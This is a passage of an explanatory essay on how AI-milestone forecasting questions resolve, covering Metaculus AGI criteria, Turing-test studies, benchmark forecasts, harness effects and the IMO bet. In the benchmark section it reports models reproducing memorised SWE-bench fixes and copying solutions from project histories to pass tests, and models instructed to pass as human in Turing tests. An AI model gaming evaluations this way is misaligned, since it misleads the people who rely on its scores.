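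General-purpose models have made such attempts much cheaper. In 2019, testing whether a machine could play StarCraft well took a lab with hundreds of specialised chips, while Zhang could test Gemini on Pokémon by writing software around a model that Google had already trained. But enthusiasts also prefer games that people want to watch. Thousands of viewers followed Claude and Gemini through Pokémon, and an Angry Birds project, though much smaller, would attract far fewer.

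## Questions that bundle several proxies

Success at one game or exam says little about a system's other abilities, so some forecasting questions combine several tests. The best known is on Metaculus. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks when somebody will first announce a single system that can pass four tests, and about 1,800 people have made forecasts. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had a bolder title but the same requirements. The system must be able to:

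- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat by text with a machine and a person and have to say which is which
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
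- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't combine four specialised programs. For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress during the game.

### The last test sets the date

The question can't resolve by demonstration until one system has passed every test. If d₁ to d₄ are the dates on which that system passes the four tests, then

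date of "yes" = the latest of d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄.

In the following example, all dates are invented.

| Test | Feasible from | Somebody runs the required version |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | March 2023 | April 2023 |
| SAT | March 2023 | June 2024 |
| Turing test | January 2025 | May 2026 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | June 2025 | October 2029 |

The question resolves to October 2029, more than four years after the last of the four tests became feasible. Running the Turing test a year sooner would not have changed that date, but trying the game in October 2026 would have resolved the question three years earlier. The last test to be run may be the one that interests the fewest people, even if it isn't the hardest.

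Adding tests to a question delays its resolution even when each test is easy. Suppose a capable system exists and people run each test at random, on average once every two years. The mean wait is two years for any particular test, but 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 4.2 years, for all four.

Someone who gives each of the four tests an 80% chance of being passed by the end of 2028 should give all four only a 41% chance if the tests are independent (0.8⁴). General progress in AI helps with every test, which raises the figure towards 80%. But a lab's interest in pronouns has little to do with its interest in a 1980s video game, so the tests remain partly independent.

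The requirement that a single system meet every criterion can delay resolution further. If one model passes the Turing test in 2026 and a different one masters the game in 2027, the question stays open.

### A Turing test without a contest

Hugh Loebner launched his prize in 1990. Every year, the organisers gave a small award to the most human-like program. They also offered a one-time prize of $25,000 for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a text conversation, but nobody ever won it. The contest last ran in its traditional form in 2018. In 2019, members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs, and the contest then ended. The Metaculus question opened in January 2020, when the format it referred to was no longer in use.

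Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened on 24 September and attracted five forecasters, whose median forecast was July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous about a month later, presumably because the contest no longer existed. The question on weakly general AI avoids this problem because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal.

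*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from May 2023, reconstructs what that type of test involved. In the 2018 final, four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning a program and a person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. According to the post, even a perfect imitation would sometimes lose by chance. If all four judges have to guess, the program fools at least two of them only 69% of the time.

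The strongest evidence on current systems comes from a study that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, released in 2025. It appeared in PNAS on 19 May 2026, according to Geekweek's *Era podrobionych ludzi. AI pierwszy raz w historii przeszła test Turinga*. The participants were students and people recruited online. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the conversations to test automated judges, describes 284 participants who each completed eight five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side, then chose which was human.

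BGR's *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* reports that interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, against 21% for GPT-4o and 23% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen had instructed the two successful models to play a young, introverted person who spends a lot of time online. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human*, the instructions asked for careless spelling and short answers, and GPT-4.5 fell to 36% without the instructions. Whether the model passed therefore depended on a paragraph of instructions, which is part of the harness. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

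The word "reliably" in the criterion matters because ELIZA would win silver in almost one in four Loebner contests if it fooled each judge with the same 23% probability.

Whether a model passes also depends on the pass mark. In his 1950 paper, Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man pretends to be a woman. People often treat a different passage in the paper as his standard, and say a machine passes if judges are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. GPT-4.5 without its persona would pass by the 70% figure but fail if it had to fool half the judges.

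Some evidence suggests that neither extending the conversations from five minutes to 25 nor using practised judges, who might ask better questions, would make a large difference. In the exit survey, Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and how much people said they knew about language models. Loebner judges weren't all specialists either; the 2014 panel included the television presenter James May.

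*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish in which judges recorded several assessments during each of 36 games. Their final assessments were right in 47% of games and wrong in 44%, with the rest undecided. Across the whole of the conversations, 37% of assessments were right and 39% wrong, so further questioning didn't help much. The model met the preregistered pass criterion. With only 36 games, however, the judges could have been noticeably better than chance. On a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), the 95% range for their final score is roughly −0.3 to 0.36.

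Together, these results make it likely that a leading lab could pass a Loebner-style test if it tried. But none of the studies used the 25-minute version with a silver-medal pass mark, so a strict judge could still reject them.

### Pronouns and school mathematics

In a typical Winograd problem, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the model has to work out what "it" is. Winogrande, the example named in the criterion, is a much larger collection of similar problems. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4, just below the required 90%. A current model would very probably pass, and checking would take an afternoon, but developers have largely moved on to harder tests, and few have a reason to advertise a result on one this old.

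The mathematics requirement is even easier to meet. Metaculus puts the 75th percentile in 2016 at 600 points, and OpenAI reported a score of 700 for GPT-4 in 2023. Systems that match the best entrants in the Putnam competition can easily do school algebra.

The limit on training data is the main obstacle. SAT exams and practice papers are widely available online, so a leading model has probably trained on far more than ten, and labs rarely disclose their training data. A lab could remove the exams, but it would have to do so before training, for the sake of a forecasting question. Taken literally, the criterion could therefore exclude every leading model, even though all of them can do the mathematics.

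### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders, avoids skulls and collects keys in an underground temple. The player scores only after long sequences of correct moves, so a program that learns by trial and error gets almost no feedback at first. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019.

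Three specialised programs then made rapid progress. In October 2018 OpenAI presented random network distillation, a method that rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. Its agent occasionally completed the first level, which contains the 24 rooms. A month later, Uber's AI lab announced Go-Explore, which remembers promising places, returns to them and explores from there. It went well beyond 24 rooms. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on this game in 2020, and Nature published a fuller account of Go-Explore in 2021.

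None of the three agents meets the criterion. One hundred hours of play at 60 frames a second is 21.6 million frames, but OpenAI's agent typically trained on about 2 billion, or some 9,000 hours, and the other two also needed billions. The first version of Go-Explore returned to promising places by restoring a saved state of the game, which a player using standard controls can't do. Agent57 was judged on its score, and a program can beat the human score without visiting every room. None of the three could hold a conversation or sit an exam either.

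They do show that a machine can explore the whole level, but not that it can learn to do so within 100 hours. Researchers who study fast learning have had little reason to check, because their usual test, the Atari 100k benchmark with its two hours of play, leaves out Montezuma's Revenge. Thorough exploration and learning from limited practice are separate lines of research, and the question requires both.

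General-purpose models offer another route, but the criterion leaves room for dispute. A language model has probably read guides to the game, and Metaculus doesn't specify whether that counts as practice. A model might also write and train a small game-playing program. Judges could disagree about whether the result is a single system or the patchwork that the "unified" rule forbids.

### Arguments about the hardest test

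The 2023 post on the Loebner Prize argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge can keep probing any weakness in a program. The program also has to hide its strengths. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the contest five times, noted that people don't usually know the exact population of Norway, so a correct answer can reveal that the contestant is a machine.

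According to the same post, an unpractised judge could typically recognise a machine within two minutes. This estimate was too pessimistic about the machines. *Who are you?* cites a study in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats of this kind, and players facing a bot were right only 60% of the time.

Other forecasters point to refusals. A judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon, and a standard chatbot will reveal itself by politely refusing on principle. A lab could train the model to brush off the request as an ordinary person would. But the forecast question resolves yes only if somebody builds such a system, and most companies want their products to admit that they are machines.

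One user of the play-money prediction site Manifold bet against its question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of Montezuma's Revenge and the rule about one unified system. Some forecasters consider the game essential because without it the question would be far from testing general intelligence. Others consider the whole list a poor guide to what matters, since all four tests are short and a system could pass them without being able to replace most office workers.

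Learning an unfamiliar environment from the screen is a different ability from answering questions, so a test of it belongs in the list. But the test doesn't have to use this particular game, and a new game with no written guides would test the ability better.

There was a strong case in 2023 that the Turing test was the main obstacle, but the results from San Diego have made it much weaker. The training-data rule, Montezuma's Revenge and the need for one system to do everything now seem more likely to be the last requirements met. Forecasts for the game alone suggest that people don't consider it far beyond today's technology. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had an estimate of 29 April 2026 for learning the game in under half an hour, which is far less than 100 hours. But only 62 people had made forecasts, and learning to play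 is a looser standard than exploring every room.

### The stronger question

Metaculus opened a harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. It also has four tests and requires a unified system. A Manifold market of the same name reproduces the rules. The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges must try hard to unmask the machine. The system must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car when given suitable robot arms, answer questions from many academic and professional fields, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on the first attempt.

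The model car will probably be the last component to be met. Robotics companies have good reasons to build machines that can assemble things, but few reasons to demonstrate this with a collector's kit. An equivalent task also counts, though, and a single success is enough.

Forecasts from October 2025 also suggest that people didn't expect the Turing test to come last. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029, four years before the median for general AI. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two questions and the tests aren't identical.

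Neither question requires anyone to run the tests, because both accept a "confident credible statement" by the developers that an existing system can meet the criteria. In the weaker question, the author and two AI experts he chooses vote only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. In the stronger question, a vote by such a committee is a third route to resolution, and the first route to succeed settles the question. The committee could decide that an existing model would be able to build the car, even if nobody had given it robotic arms and its developer had made no claim.

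These routes bring both questions closer to measuring what is possible, because people can judge what a system could do if somebody tested it. A question can also resolve before anyone has attempted the least popular test. But someone still has to choose to use these routes, and a developer gains little from announcing that its model can explore a temple in an Atari game. By 26 October 2026, neither question had resolved.

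Both questions have changed since 2020. Metaculus renamed the weaker one but kept its four tests, as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) shows. The stronger question's requirements changed. The Manifold version requires at least 75% in every subject of the question-and-answer test as well as 90% on average, but by February 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* showed only the 90% average. The test covers 57 subjects, so a system could now score 40% in one and still pass by averaging 91% in the rest. Forecasts made before and after the change are therefore about slightly different questions.

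Some people think even the stronger question's criteria are too easy to meet. In April 2026, Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76%, although hardly anyone had traded on it.

### How the forecasts have moved

In May 2023 the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance that a weakly general system would arrive by July 2024. When a user opened the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. The Metaculus question had not resolved by either date. The table shows medians on later dates.

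| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

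In July 2025, the Metaculus question on weakly general AI had 1,663 forecasters and a median of 2 May 2027. The median moved almost 16 months later over the following year, then almost a year earlier between July and October 2026, to 3 September 2027. The median for general AI was then 8 November 2030. Anyone who quotes a median from these questions should therefore give the exact date on which it was recorded. Small changes mean little, since the median for general AI moved by about seven months in less than three weeks in early 2026.

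Some of the shift towards later dates can happen without forecasters changing their minds about the technology. Each month without a resolution rules out another possible date, so a forecaster who had expected a result in 2025 eventually has to choose a later year. This can happen even if every test is already feasible but one of them has not been run.

The reasons forecasters give have little to do with the tests. Metaculus lets users propose "key factors" that might affect a forecast and vote on them, and none of those displayed for either question mentions the tests' pronouns, model cars or Montezuma's Revenge. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* listed factors for general AI that included a Chinese war with Taiwan (84 votes), strong regulation by the US government (52) and a collapse in funding for AI companies (16). For the weaker question in October 2025, a war over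 Taiwan had 27 votes, followed by an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna with 22.

This lends some support to the suspicion that many forecasters are predicting their own idea of general AI rather than applying the written criteria. Others reply that regular Metaculus users are used to reading resolution criteria closely. The list of factors can't settle the disagreement, because it shows what users think could change the forecast, not why it moved in the past.

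In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026, already in the past, to 1 November 2029. This may be partly because some people hadn't updated their forecasts. But a past date can also be a sensible answer, because the question resolves to the day somebody first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, even if the system is judged to qualify only later. A forecaster who gives a date in September 2026 may believe that the system already exists but that nobody has yet put it through all four tests.

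## Benchmarks and competitions that attract effort

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Developers run popular benchmarks on almost every new model because a high score helps to sell it, while few have any reason to run the four Metaculus tests. Most benchmarks need only a model, a computer and some money, with no jury, opponent or audience, so the wait for an attempt is short. A low score on a popular benchmark is therefore fairly good evidence that the tasks are still too hard.

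But this attention can also lead people to work on the test itself. The score can then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure, and a question can resolve "yes" because a lab has become good at the test. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Work aimed at a benchmark can also improve a model outside the test. A company that trains its model on software bugs to raise its score on a bug-fixing benchmark may also make it better at fixing customers' bugs. A higher score is misleading when it comes from something that won't help outside the test, such as having seen the answers.

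### Five forecasts for 2025

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best AI score on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later compared the answers with the outcomes. The 421 forecasters came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. They expected fast progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030.

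| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bugs from real software projects | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

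Two of the benchmarks have a second starting score because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Many respondents thought labs would avoid reporting high scores on hacking tasks because they would bring unwelcome scrutiny. These respondents were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do, and they overestimated how much companies would hold back. Epoch AI inferred this from the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, and thought that others had failed to extend the existing trend.

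The survey itself also contributed to the error. It listed 35% as the best score so far, but Binksmith and colleagues later found that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Any expectation that labs would not publish their scores can therefore explain only part of the error.

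On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. The question asked for the best score on the "original 7" tasks, but the reported 1.13, which makes the forecast look almost perfect, is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Gemini's average over all seven would have been 0.95 if it had scored 0.5 on both missing tasks, and 1.24 if it had scored 1.5 on both. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have beaten Gemini if tested. Even on a well-known benchmark, the best result can go unrecorded when the benchmark takes more work to run than a set of short questions.

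Forecasters expected effort to pay off most on SWE-bench Verified, noting that labs optimize their models for it. Epoch AI adds that some people's job is to raise the score. Yet the best score fell seven points short of the forecast. The starting score may be part of the reason. The 71.7% for o3 was the best of five attempts, and Binksmith and colleagues accept only one, because a working programmer can't check a fix against the hidden tests and pick the version that passes. The best score with one attempt in December 2024 was 62%, so respondents who extrapolated from o3's score started about ten points too high.

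The overall median forecast for FrontierMath matched the outcome partly by luck. According to Epoch AI, the median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered after it, so the errors offset each other when the groups were combined. The 24% for o3 also came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI, which used its own tests for the final outcome, never measured more than 18.7% for that model.

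In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks, and they have since changed a tenth of the instructions again. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the original tasks and AI completed 72.6% of a largely different set, so the scores do not show that AI overtook the students.

### Flawed tests and remembered answers

Mistakes in SWE-bench Verified probably explain more of the shortfall there. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix that passes every hidden test.

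OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers checked each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). In one, the tests require a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests check for three bugs but the description covers only one.

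If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The 80.9% at the end of 2025 would then be close to the maximum, and the forecast of 88% would have been impossible to reach however good the models became.

But models do pass some of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. On one of these, the model's reasoning included information recalled from the release notes for the finished software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for details of the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. In one case Gemini did this when given only the problem's ID.

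Flawed tests therefore lower the score and remembered answers raise it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because it competes on these benchmarks, but some of the examples it published count against its own model. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI soon withdrew that recommendation. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which human engineers judged 249 of the tasks to be broken and a review assisted by AI agents flagged 200.

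Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some broken ones. These account for at least 7.7 points of its score, or 14.4 points by the engineers' count. Some tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

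Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise, though. If models had gone from failing all 249 of them to passing them all, the score would have risen only 34 points, so at least 23 of the 57 points came from sound tasks. Coding ability very likely improved a lot in those eight months, but copying may have inflated the gain on sound tasks too, so a forecaster can't tell from the score how large the improvement was.

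### One model, two harnesses

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, used a simple harness so that models from different companies would compete under the same conditions.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI blamed that harness for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor official score of 7.8%. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them. These changes raised Sol's score on the public games, which anyone can play, from 13.3%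 to 38.3%.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results with two harnesses on the same day. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The scores below, from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, are for games the foundation doesn't publish.

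| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A forecasting question about whether a model would score 80% by the end of September would have resolved "no" with the Standard harness and "yes" with the adapter.

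Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW made the same mistake, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize says that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows fair comparisons between companies. OpenAI argues that its settings are the ones people use in its products. As with the Putnam problems, the result with the more helpful harness is better evidence of what a leading lab can build. Neither score shows that Astra has general intelligence, and the foundation explicitly doesn't claim that it does. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most problems outside them.

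The same issue came up in a Manifold market on which lab would first reach 50%. Its creator didn't want to count third-party harnesses, because the question would then be about who first submitted one for verification. This was a reasonable worry. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, and it cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

The scoring rules can change as well. Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* opened before the foundation made its scoring more generous. The market's creator adopted the new rules because the data needed for the old ones wasn't public. Astra passed 50% with both harnesses, but traders who bet before the change were forecasting a harder target.

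"Human level" is ambiguous here. The foundation says people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones, because the scoring penalises wasted moves.

### Prizes with their own limits

ARC Prize reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to a 2025 prize contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The best entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Outside the contest, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle.

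The two figures measure different things, because contestants had to work within a strict limit on computing. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* counted only the winning entry. It resolved "no", and would have done so even if a commercial model had solved every puzzle. A cost limit caused a similar problem in another Manifold market, on reaching 85% on an ARC test. One commenter noted that o3 had passed 85% but had cost far too much to count.

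These limits are useful for forecasting what AI can do cheaply, but misleading for forecasting whether it can do the task at all.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, became a goal for AI researchers long before an AI could win a medal. Contestants attempt six problems worth seven points each over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Researchers set up the IMO Grand Challenge for an AI that could win gold, and the trading firm XTX Markets later funded a $10 million prize for mathematical AI. Google DeepMind also built systems specifically for Olympiad problems.

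In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on the risks of AI, disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave a probability of less than 8% to an AI winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The AI had to exist before the contest and keep to the time limits.

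Yudkowsky and Christiano bet reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky had given a 16% probability to an AI winning gold, and Christiano 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1), and someone who had trusted both equally would then give him twice Christiano's weight. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit (log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13), and the same person would give him about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight. Christiano added that it would also be reasonable to change one's view less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

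Yudkowsky and Christiano were forecasting different events. The Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the forecast fail "even where the technical capability exists". His alternative, quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market based on the bet, was a better than 16% chance of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano was forecasting a gold by an AI built before the July 2025 contest. He said he would have given about 10% if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

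The later deadline would also have been a problem, because models could have trained on the published solutions by then. One trader in the Manifold market expected models to solve the 2025 problems by December for this reason.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in detail how he would judge the result:

- The AI had to solve enough problems completely, with no partial credit.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one, but it had to find any required answers itself.
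- The developers had to choose the system in advance and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- They could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best one.
- He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In 2024, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and reached the silver standard, one point short of gold, but they took far longer than contestants were allowed. People also argued about how much help the systems had received. In a comment on *AI achieves silver medal standard*, one reader claimed that the AI had been given the answers to three problems and only had to prove them, but later largely withdrew the claim.

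The 2024 result also shows how much a single clause can matter. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance to an AI solving the "hardest problem" at one of the contests. This was usually problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as happened in 2024. DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 but not problem 3, so they would not have met the criterion even without a time limit.

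In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model had worked under the same rules as the contestants, without tools or internet access. Three former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's. Christiano's rules allowed either method. A question that required official grading would have counted only Google's result.

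| Criterion | Do the July 2025 results meet it? |
|---|---|
| Gold by an AI built before the contest, within contest time | Yes, if the companies' accounts are accurate |
| Technical capability exists by the end of 2025 | Yes |
| Gold by an AI released as open source before the contest | No, both models were unreleased |
| Gold score reported within a month, within contest time | Yes |
| AI solves the hardest problem | No, both models failed problem 6 |

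The fourth criterion comes from Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. The market on the bet itself required Christiano or Yudkowsky to acknowledge a success. Its price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, according to a comment under Christiano's post, and traders who had bought "yes" made a profit.

Yudkowsky clearly had the better forecast for gold, but the medal was a noisy measure from the start. Christiano had realised in 2022 that some years' problems suit machines. A former jury member of another contest replied that a specialised program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper while being nowhere near solving its hardest problem. Christiano later estimated that an AI limited to the kinds of problem he thought easiest for machines could win gold in 10–20% of years. People who set themselves a yearly target get several chances at a paper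 that suits their system. If the years are independent, such an AI would have a 34–59% chance of at least one gold in four contests.

The 2025 winners don't seem to have been narrow systems of that kind. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the result did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Luck therefore still played a part, since both companies could have missed gold with the same models if some of those five problems had been slightly harder.

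### The scores behind the forecasts

Forecasters who extend trends in AI need comparable scores for many models over several years. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checks whether the public record supplies them. Costa had wanted to forecast AI milestones but found the data too patchy. His audit, a single-author preprint produced independently and without outside funding, covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026.

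One common method relates the computing power used to train a model to what the model can do. Costa used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as the measure of ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Only seven of the 62 systems had figures for both computing power and time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no estimate of computing power, largely because of company secrecy. None of the 35 open systems had a published METR time horizon, although anyone could download and test them.

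Changes to a benchmark also affect the trend. METR revised its tests, and Costa compared the seven systems measured with both versions. On average, when the time horizon doubled under the old version, it increased 2.3-fold under the new one, with a 95% range from about 2.0 to 2.6. At that rate, a model with eight times another's time horizon under the old version would have about twelve times under the new one. Anyone writing a question about when models will reach a given time horizon therefore has to specify which version counts.

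Costa found that 73.2% of the measurements in his record, 52 out of 71, came from METR. That share is high partly because METR measured 26 of his systems at two success rates each, which apparently accounts for all 52 measurements. If each system counts once, the share falls to 26 out of 45, or 58%. It would also change with a different choice of systems and benchmarks, and Costa says that his percentages describe only his own sample.

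His advice to state the benchmark version, harness, budget and source of every score is still sound, and OSWorld and ARC-AGI-3 show why. However, he examined the data forecasters use, not the accuracy of their forecasts. The AI Digest respondents had the same patchy data and still came within about 13 points on three of the four benchmarks scored in percentages. Their worst forecast, for Cybench, would have been much closer if the survey had included a score US government testers had already measured.

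## Questions that turn on a company's decision

Some forecasters expected low scores on the Cybench hacking test because they thought companies would not publish high ones. Many other questions depend on companies more directly, because they resolve "yes" only when a company releases a model, announces something or assigns a risk level.

Four dates are easy to confuse: when an ability exists inside a lab, when somebody shows it publicly, when the company offers it to users, and when many people use it. In 2026 these dates differed for several OpenAI systems.

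| System | Existed inside OpenAI | Shown publicly | Offered to users | Widely used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | By 18 August | 3 September | Selected organisations on 3 September, paying customers soon after | Depends on the threshold |
| Astra's strongest cyber functions | By 1 September | Early September, in OpenAI's own results | A small group of trusted testers | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | Only in press descriptions | No | No |
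| An upcoming cyber model | By early November | Early November, through the bugs it found | Not by 8 November | No |

Outsiders usually know only the latest possible date for the first column. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was already assessing Astra on 18 August, but the model may have had most of its abilities weeks earlier. The model in the last row appears in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which cites The Verge. OpenAI said this model had found 948 bugs in the Linux kernel that let a user gain privileges they shouldn't have. That result could count toward a question about what AI can do, but not one about what customers can buy.

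### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In mid-September 2026 a forecaster might have asked, "Will OpenAI release GPT-6.1 Astra by 31 October?" OpenAI had planned an October launch, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The question's criterion is release, so the answer is "no".

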